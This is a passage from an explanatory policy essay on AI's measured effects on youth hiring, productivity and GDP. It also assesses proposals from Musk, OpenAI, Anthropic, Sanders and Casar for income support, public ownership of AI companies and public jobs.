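The effect on the economy as a whole is small. People aged 22 to 25 held less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal about 1 percent of employment.

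The researchers do not claim that AI caused the pattern. They checked whether other differences between occupations could explain it, this time comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
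| Working from home | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | A rise of 1 to a fall of 19 |
| All three | 8 points | A rise of 3 to a fall of 19 |

Higher interest rates explain almost none of the decline, although technology executives and investors often blame them. Education explains about half of it, which could mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But colleges mostly teach written, standardized knowledge, which AI handles well, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the AI explanation. However, exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. AI probably caused some of the decline, but the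 study cannot establish how much.

### Evidence from other countries

Hiring has followed a similar pattern in France. In *Generative AI*, a post published by the country's central bank in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent drop in junior hiring for office jobs.

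Fewer French contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The change can still hurt young people who find temporary work. They may be unable to rent an apartment, because landlords and banks in France often want to see a permanent contract.

Evidence from other countries gives reason for caution. In November, the news site Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that linked the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. But young Swedes were finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields, while employment of older workers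 was rising.

Programming is the most plausible case of AI replacing workers. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reported that employment in the sector had fallen over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while the value of its output rose. Part of that fall may not be due to AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, argues that technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse for layoffs. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, also found that companies sometimes blame AI for job cuts they make for other reasons.

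### How much AI has added to output

AI has raised US output, though mostly through companies' spending on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom. He found that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Spending on them was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which does not add to US output.

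Rising AI share prices also made investors richer, and some of them spent more. With this spending included, AI had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. For now, AI may be creating more American jobs through construction and shareholders' spending than it removes through automation.

Plans that assume great abundance need AI to let the economy produce more from the same workers and resources. Furman left this effect out of his estimate because the signs of it were "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he suggested in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Output per hour grew by about 14 percent over that period.

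Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most of the recent improvement in productivity growth began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a stricter measure of productivity, which excludes gains from extra equipment and from working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

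Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the study of young workers, is more optimistic. In February the government cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, and he took this as evidence that AI's productivity gains were finally visible, Fortune (2026) reported. If fewer people produced the same output, productivity was higher than it had seemed, but the revision does not show that AI was the cause. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, still saw no sign of AI in the employment, productivity or inflation figures.

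The extra output that Furman attributes to the boom comes to roughly $190 billion a year. Even if the government collected all of it, each adult would get only about $700 a year, or less than $60 a month.

Furman expects productivity growth to reach about 2.5 percent a year, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At that rate, output per hour would be 28 percent higher in 2036, the year by which Musk thinks money will stop mattering, and would take more than 90 years to grow tenfold. If hours worked did not increase, the economy would take more than 16 years to grow by half, the point at which Altman's 2021 tax would reach its full rate.

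Anthropic's early measures don't depend on very fast growth, but its permanent income support partly does, because growth of 2.5 percent would leave much less room for taxes that discourage investment.

### Why the figures may mislead

Furman's forecast could turn out far too low, because AI is improving much faster than economic data can be collected and published. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The latest payroll records in the Stanford study are from June, and at METR's rate that length would nearly triple between the end of June and early December.

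A model may also be able to do a job long before any employer uses it that way. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a major technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then businesses adopt it, and only then do productivity and employment change measurably. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that only about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

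Larger firms are further along, but many are still experimenting. In a survey by Genre and Parpais (2026), 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that US executives believed AI had helped their companies more than measured results showed. The gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than cost cutting, which may be one reason layoffs have been rare.

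Slow adoption could mean that large job losses are still to come, or that companies will keep finding other work for their staff. Euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster job growth, according to Banque de France (2026). But successful firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, and firms' expectations may change once the software can do more.

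The AI boom may be hiding some of the damage. If share prices fell and data center construction slowed, unemployment might rise by about 0.3 percentage points as the boost Furman measured disappeared. He thinks this would not resemble a recession if his model is right. But these people would lose their jobs because AI had disappointed investors, not because it had taken over their work.

### What would be happening now under each plan

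Musk has not said when his checks should start or what should trigger them, so current conditions don't settle whether they should begin now under his proposal. If Congress sent them now, it would add to demand while unemployment is 4 percent and inflation is 3.7 percent. His argument for creating money requires output to grow first.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's automatic benefits would have started, because OpenAI left the thresholds for others to define. Under the invented 6 percent unemployment trigger used earlier to illustrate the proposal, the extra payments would be off, because unemployment averaged 4.1 percent from September to November. About 3.4 million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach 6 percent.

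With a trigger based on a different statistic, the government might already be paying benefits. Congress could, for example, have set payments to begin when young people's employment in exposed jobs fell 15 percent behind, which happened in July 2025 by the researchers' current measure. The government would then have been paying for more than a year to address a problem that may be only partly due to AI. OpenAI's paper also proposed steps that need no trigger, so work on the Public Wealth Fund and existing benefit programs could be under way.

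Anthropic's framework is the clearest about timing. Its first-level measures, such as capital accounts, wage insurance and retention credits, would already be starting, because the company recommends them even when unemployment is below 5 percent. The second level is 10 percent unemployment, which would require about 10 million more unemployed people.

This leaves a gap for young people, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. A graduate who can't find a job could get a training grant now, but no monthly payments until unemployment reached about 10 percent. Young people could struggle to find work for years without pushing the national rate that high.

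### Waiting for evidence or building early

With unemployment this low, many companies claiming a retention credit today would be keeping workers they needed anyway. Waiting would save that money and might produce better policies, because another year or two of payroll data could show whether the gap spreads to workers in their thirties. If it did, wage insurance would become more useful, but if it stayed among the youngest, the money would be better spent helping people find a first job.

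But waiting is also risky, because unemployment can rise faster than governments act. It rose from 5 percent in April 2008 to 10 percent in October 2009. When Amodei's company published its framework, it acknowledged that AI might make some of the proposals inadequate before anyone could carry them out.

The strongest case for acting early is for replacing the computer systems that deliver benefits. States take years to replace them, and new ones would be useful in any recession, including one that followed a crash in AI shares. The old systems coped badly when the rules changed suddenly during the pandemic. Better statistics on hiring and AI use would also cost little, and the quality of later decisions about what should trigger payments will be limited by the quality of that data.

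A public fund would also benefit from an early start, but it would take a long time to pay out much. If the government invested $100 billion a year from 2027 and earned 5 percent, the fund would hold about $1.26 trillion after ten years. If it started five years later, the fund would hold about $550 billion at the same date. At a 4 percent payout, the early fund could pay each US resident about $147 a year and the late one about $65, and neither amount would replace a lost wage. A fund is therefore worth building now only as a long-term investment, and people who lose their jobs in the next decade will need cash from another source.

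Cash for everyone is the easiest measure to postpone, provided that Congress passes the law and the payment systems work before people need the money. It is also the most expensive measure to start by mistake, because monthly checks of $1,000 would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

Congress could therefore start cheaper programs on weaker evidence. A sustained fall in youth hiring might trigger payments to people looking for their first job. There were 778,000 of them in October, and paying each $1,000 a month would cost about $9 billion a year. If the fall had little to do with AI, the money would still have gone to young people without work.

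## Who would control the payments, and whether income can replace work

Even a well-timed payment would leave people dependent on whoever sent it. Most replies to Musk's April post were skeptical, according to The Washington Times, and some raised concerns about government power. The conservative commentator Justin Haskins warned that the checks would expand federal power over ordinary Americans. Richard Heart, an influencer, suggested that the government could withhold the checks for political reasons.

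### Dependence on the government

The best reply is that officials have little to decide when the law promises everyone the same payment, and far more say over a research grant or a disaster loan. Social Security, for example, pays about 70 million people by formula, and Congress doesn't have to approve the money each year. Its payments went out as usual during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, while many of the 42 million people on food assistance got their November benefits late.

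But the government has sometimes used Social Security for political ends. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into the program for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. The Supreme Court upheld that law 5–4 in 1960, ruling that workers have no property right to future benefits. In April 2025 the Trump administration listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead in Social Security's records to push them to leave the country. The listing made it hard for them to work legally or use a bank.

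A government would find it hard to end a universal payment for everyone, but easier to cut off a small, unpopular group. Musk's checks would go to about 270 million adults, and many of them would vote against a politician who stopped the payments, but far fewer would notice if the government cut off several thousand people.

Congress could reduce this danger by making age and residence the only conditions and requiring a hearing before anyone lost a payment. Musk has proposed neither, but officials would have less to judge with his checks than with Anthropic's payments to first-time job seekers, who would have to document their searches.

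Even a permanent law would not guarantee the size of the payments. Social Security's retirement fund will probably run out by 2032. Unless Congress acts, the program will then be able to pay only what it collects, and benefits will fall by roughly a quarter.

### Dependence on AI companies

Altman's idea of giving people computing power raises a similar worry about companies. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks argues that public cash treats people as citizens, while a compute allowance treats them as customers. Voters can change a public program through elections, and recipients can spend cash on anything, including a campaign against the people whose taxes paid for it.

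A compute allowance is worth something only while a company honors it. If a shop owner used hers to run an AI bookkeeper, the company could retire the model, change its prices or close her account for breaking its rules. If the company went bankrupt, she might have to wait with its other creditors for compensation.

The law could require every large AI company to accept the same credits, so the shop owner could switch suppliers, much as people on food assistance can choose among grocery stores. That would protect her from one company's decisions, but less so if only three or four companies sold what she needed.

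Weeks extends the criticism to OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, but it is weaker there because the government could run that fund. She recommends Norway's fund as a model because parliament sets its mandate and the fund publishes all its holdings. A US fund could follow the same rules, but the payments would still depend partly on AI companies' profits. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this would tie social programs to the industry's success.

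### Owning AI companies while regulating them

When OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Altman suggested that the stake could improve relations between the industry and regulators, TechSpot reported. In the Financial Times that week, he wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

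The conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 20 percent, the public's 5 percent stake would lose about $8.5 billion, or $25 per US resident. Few officials would approve a dangerous model to avoid that loss. If strict rules caused the same 20 percent fall across all the companies in Sanders's proposed fund, the public would lose $1.4 trillion, or about $4,100 per resident, and people would see their yearly payments shrink.

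*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) warns that public ownership would give the government incentives to keep AI companies from ever failing. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* shares that concern, although it favors stronger regulation. It also offers two counterexamples: governments restrict cigarettes even though they tax them, and Britain promoted electric cars despite collecting a lot of tax from fossil fuels.

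Those examples show that revenue doesn't always decide policy, but a cigarette tax gives the government no reason to prefer one brand. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of a rival would gain whenever a customer switched from the rival to OpenAI. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that a stake would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval". Equal stakes in all the leading companies, which OpenAI suggested, would remove most of the bias among them but could still put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

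### Shares with and without votes

Shares without votes would not remove the conflict of interest, because the public would still lose money when a regulator's decision lowered the share price.

Sanders wants enough voting shares to give the public decision-making power. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he could not support a 50 percent stake. Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that AI executives disliked the idea that Americans could say no to harmful projects.

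Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, as described in his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an independent commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The public would also have as many board seats as the private owners.

Half the votes are enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. The commission could stop a merger, for example, but it would need support from private owners or their directors to make a company spend more on safety. The board seats would probably matter more than the shareholder votes, since shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a product.

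In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) see public ownership as a way for people to influence how AI changes work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for taking stakes in more than two dozen companies with little public discussion, but point out that such stakes are common abroad, with Volkswagen as one example.

Volkswagen is a precedent for partial public ownership, but its record also shows that a public stake may not prevent misconduct. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 percent of the company's votes and two seats on its supervisory board. The state's representatives did not stop Volkswagen from rigging diesel emissions tests for years. The cheating ended only after American regulators, who owned no part of the company, exposed it in 2015.

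A regulator can also stop a dangerous AI model without owning shares in the company that made it. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and would let the government block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wants safeguards against political favoritism because he thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

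His approach suits dangers that Congress can define in advance. It would not help people who objected to a legal plan, such as a product designed to replace call center workers. Sanders's directors could vote against such a plan, but each profitable product they blocked could reduce the money available for the public's dividend.

### What the companies and their leaders stand to gain

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described OpenAI's April paper as communications work that provided "cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that such large changes would require a great deal of political work (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He wanted the industry to put its lobbying skills and political money behind them.

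OpenAI's record partly supports the charge. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required outside audits and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI's April paper recommends both audits and incident reporting. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules instead of the federal government. By June, though, OpenAI was encouraging key states to pass uniform AI laws, Semafor reported, so it does not seem to oppose all state regulation.

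Critics also point to political spending by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC, and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, according to Gizmodo. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June.

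OpenAI replied in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity. Personal and company donations are different, but Brockman's personal interests overlap heavily with OpenAI's. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a report that Brockman had disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion. The couple's 2025 gift to Leading the Future was less than 0.1 percent of that.

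Weeks goes too far when she describes this spending as an attack on the welfare state. Leading the Future campaigns on AI regulation, so its spending is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders would accept higher taxes. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom Weeks quotes, questioned whether they would be willing to pay. OpenAI could answer her by endorsing a bill with a specific tax rate.

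Several people who doubted OpenAI's motives still praised parts of the paper. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had clashed with OpenAI, considered it a real improvement on the company's earlier, vaguer documents. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024 but credited OpenAI with writing them down. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that no one had a bigger stake in the debate than OpenAI, but that the paper was a starting point worth taking seriously.

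Altman told Axios (2026) that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, and that he wanted a serious debate about them. That does not answer Leicht's question of what OpenAI would do to get the ideas adopted. In October, according to Stan, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future started the election cycle with roughly $100 million and ended it with just over $20 million. In close races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost.

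Musk also benefits if the public accepts AI and robots, and the Treasury would fund the checks he proposes with new money, without a new tax on his companies. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, quoted by Weeks, accuses tech leaders of pushing for smaller government while making proposals that need a capable one. This fits Musk better than OpenAI. While Musk was leading DOGE, the Social Security Administration, whose experience would be useful for sending universal checks, announced plans to cut about 7,000 of its 57,000 staff. In Musk's favor, he predicted universal high income in 2023, well before AI became a major election issue.

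Anthropic's political money supports stricter rules. The company has given significant funding to Public First, a network that spent about $15 million backing Bores. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm and barred it from spending the money on elections. That condition has a limited effect because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

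Stricter rules could also benefit Anthropic if smaller competitors found them too expensive to follow. Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing", but he thinks opposition to data centers comes largely from broader economic anxiety. Income support that eased this anxiety would make it easier for his company to expand. These interests are a good reason for people outside the industry to set the tax rates and the size of any public stake, though they don't make the proposals bad.

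### Purpose without a job

Even a well-run program might give people money without giving them much to do. In another reply to Musk's April post, an account called The Vigilant Fox wrote that no check could replace the sense of purpose many people get from work.

Musk himself said in 2023 that people might struggle to find meaning if they could not build a career (Fortune, 2023). The next year he put the chance of a "benign" future at about 80 percent. In that future, probably nobody would have a job and everyone could have whatever goods they wanted. But he asked, if machines could do everything better than you, "does your life have meaning?" (Fortune, 2024). His checks would provide income in that future but would not resolve his concern about meaning.

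Amodei considers meaning and purpose "ultimately more important" than income, but he doesn't think policy can provide them directly. He thinks it can slow job losses and support people financially while society works out what comes next. He is optimistic because people still devote their lives to chess and mountain climbing, even though machines can do both better.

His examples are more encouraging for champions such as chess grandmasters, who have fans and rivals, than for everyone else. A former payroll clerk who takes up chess may enjoy it very much, but no one depends on her to play it, as people once depended on her to finish the payroll.

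An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh provides unusually direct evidence on whether income can replace work. The economists Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to a paid job, a cash payment of equal value or a control group. They reported in 2022 that the job improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did. Two-thirds of those who worked were willing to continue for a while without pay.

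The refugees had few other ways to spend their time, so the effect might be smaller for an American with hobbies, a car and friends nearby. Many retirees also live happily without jobs, but they have usually finished a career, and most people their age have stopped working too. A 30-year-old who never found a first job would be in a very different position.

### The case for public jobs

Greg Casar, a sponsor of the House bill to tax AI, would use the revenue to employ people. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) argues that most Americans want "to work hard at jobs worth doing" and rejects the idea that a basic income would make mass unemployment tolerable. He also supports retraining, but compares offering only training during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons to passengers on the Titanic.

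Casar's model is the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935 to give unemployed people public work. At its peak in 1938, it employed about 3.3 million people, or 6 percent of the labor force. The same share of today's labor force would be about 10 million people, roughly the increase in unemployment needed to reach Anthropic's second level. At $60,000 each, their wages would cost about $600 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of the cost of sending every adult $1,000 a month, and each worker would receive five times as much as someone receiving the checks.

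The tax might not raise enough money. Casar wants to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them and to adjust the tax rate as needed. If AI companies took in $1 trillion a year, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic do now, raising $600 billion would require a 60 percent tax on their revenue. Casar cites the Universal Service Fund, which charges telephone companies a fee to subsidize service for people with low incomes. The government adjusts that fee every quarter. It rose from about 6 percent of the companies' long-distance and international revenue in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025, largely because that revenue shrank. An AI tax rate could climb for the same reason if competition drove down the price of AI while AI kept replacing workers.

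Casar would accept the tax slowing AI adoption, because workers would have more time to adapt. But if the tax also delayed AI's productivity gains, the jobs program would have less money.

Anthropic would also fund more jobs in its most severe scenario. It acknowledges that not everyone believes work provides something income cannot, but argues that the jobs would be worth funding anyway because schools and health care already lack staff. That is a better reason for a jobs program than purpose alone, since people are unlikely to find much meaning in work nobody needs. However, a laid-off programmer may be unsuited to caring for a person with dementia, and some people cannot work at all, so a jobs program would still need cash support alongside it.

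A public job also gives officials more power over a person than an unconditional check does, because a supervisor can fire her. During the 1938 elections, WPA officials in several states were accused of pressuring workers to support particular candidates. Congress responded the next year with the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees and bars officials from using public jobs or relief payments to influence votes.
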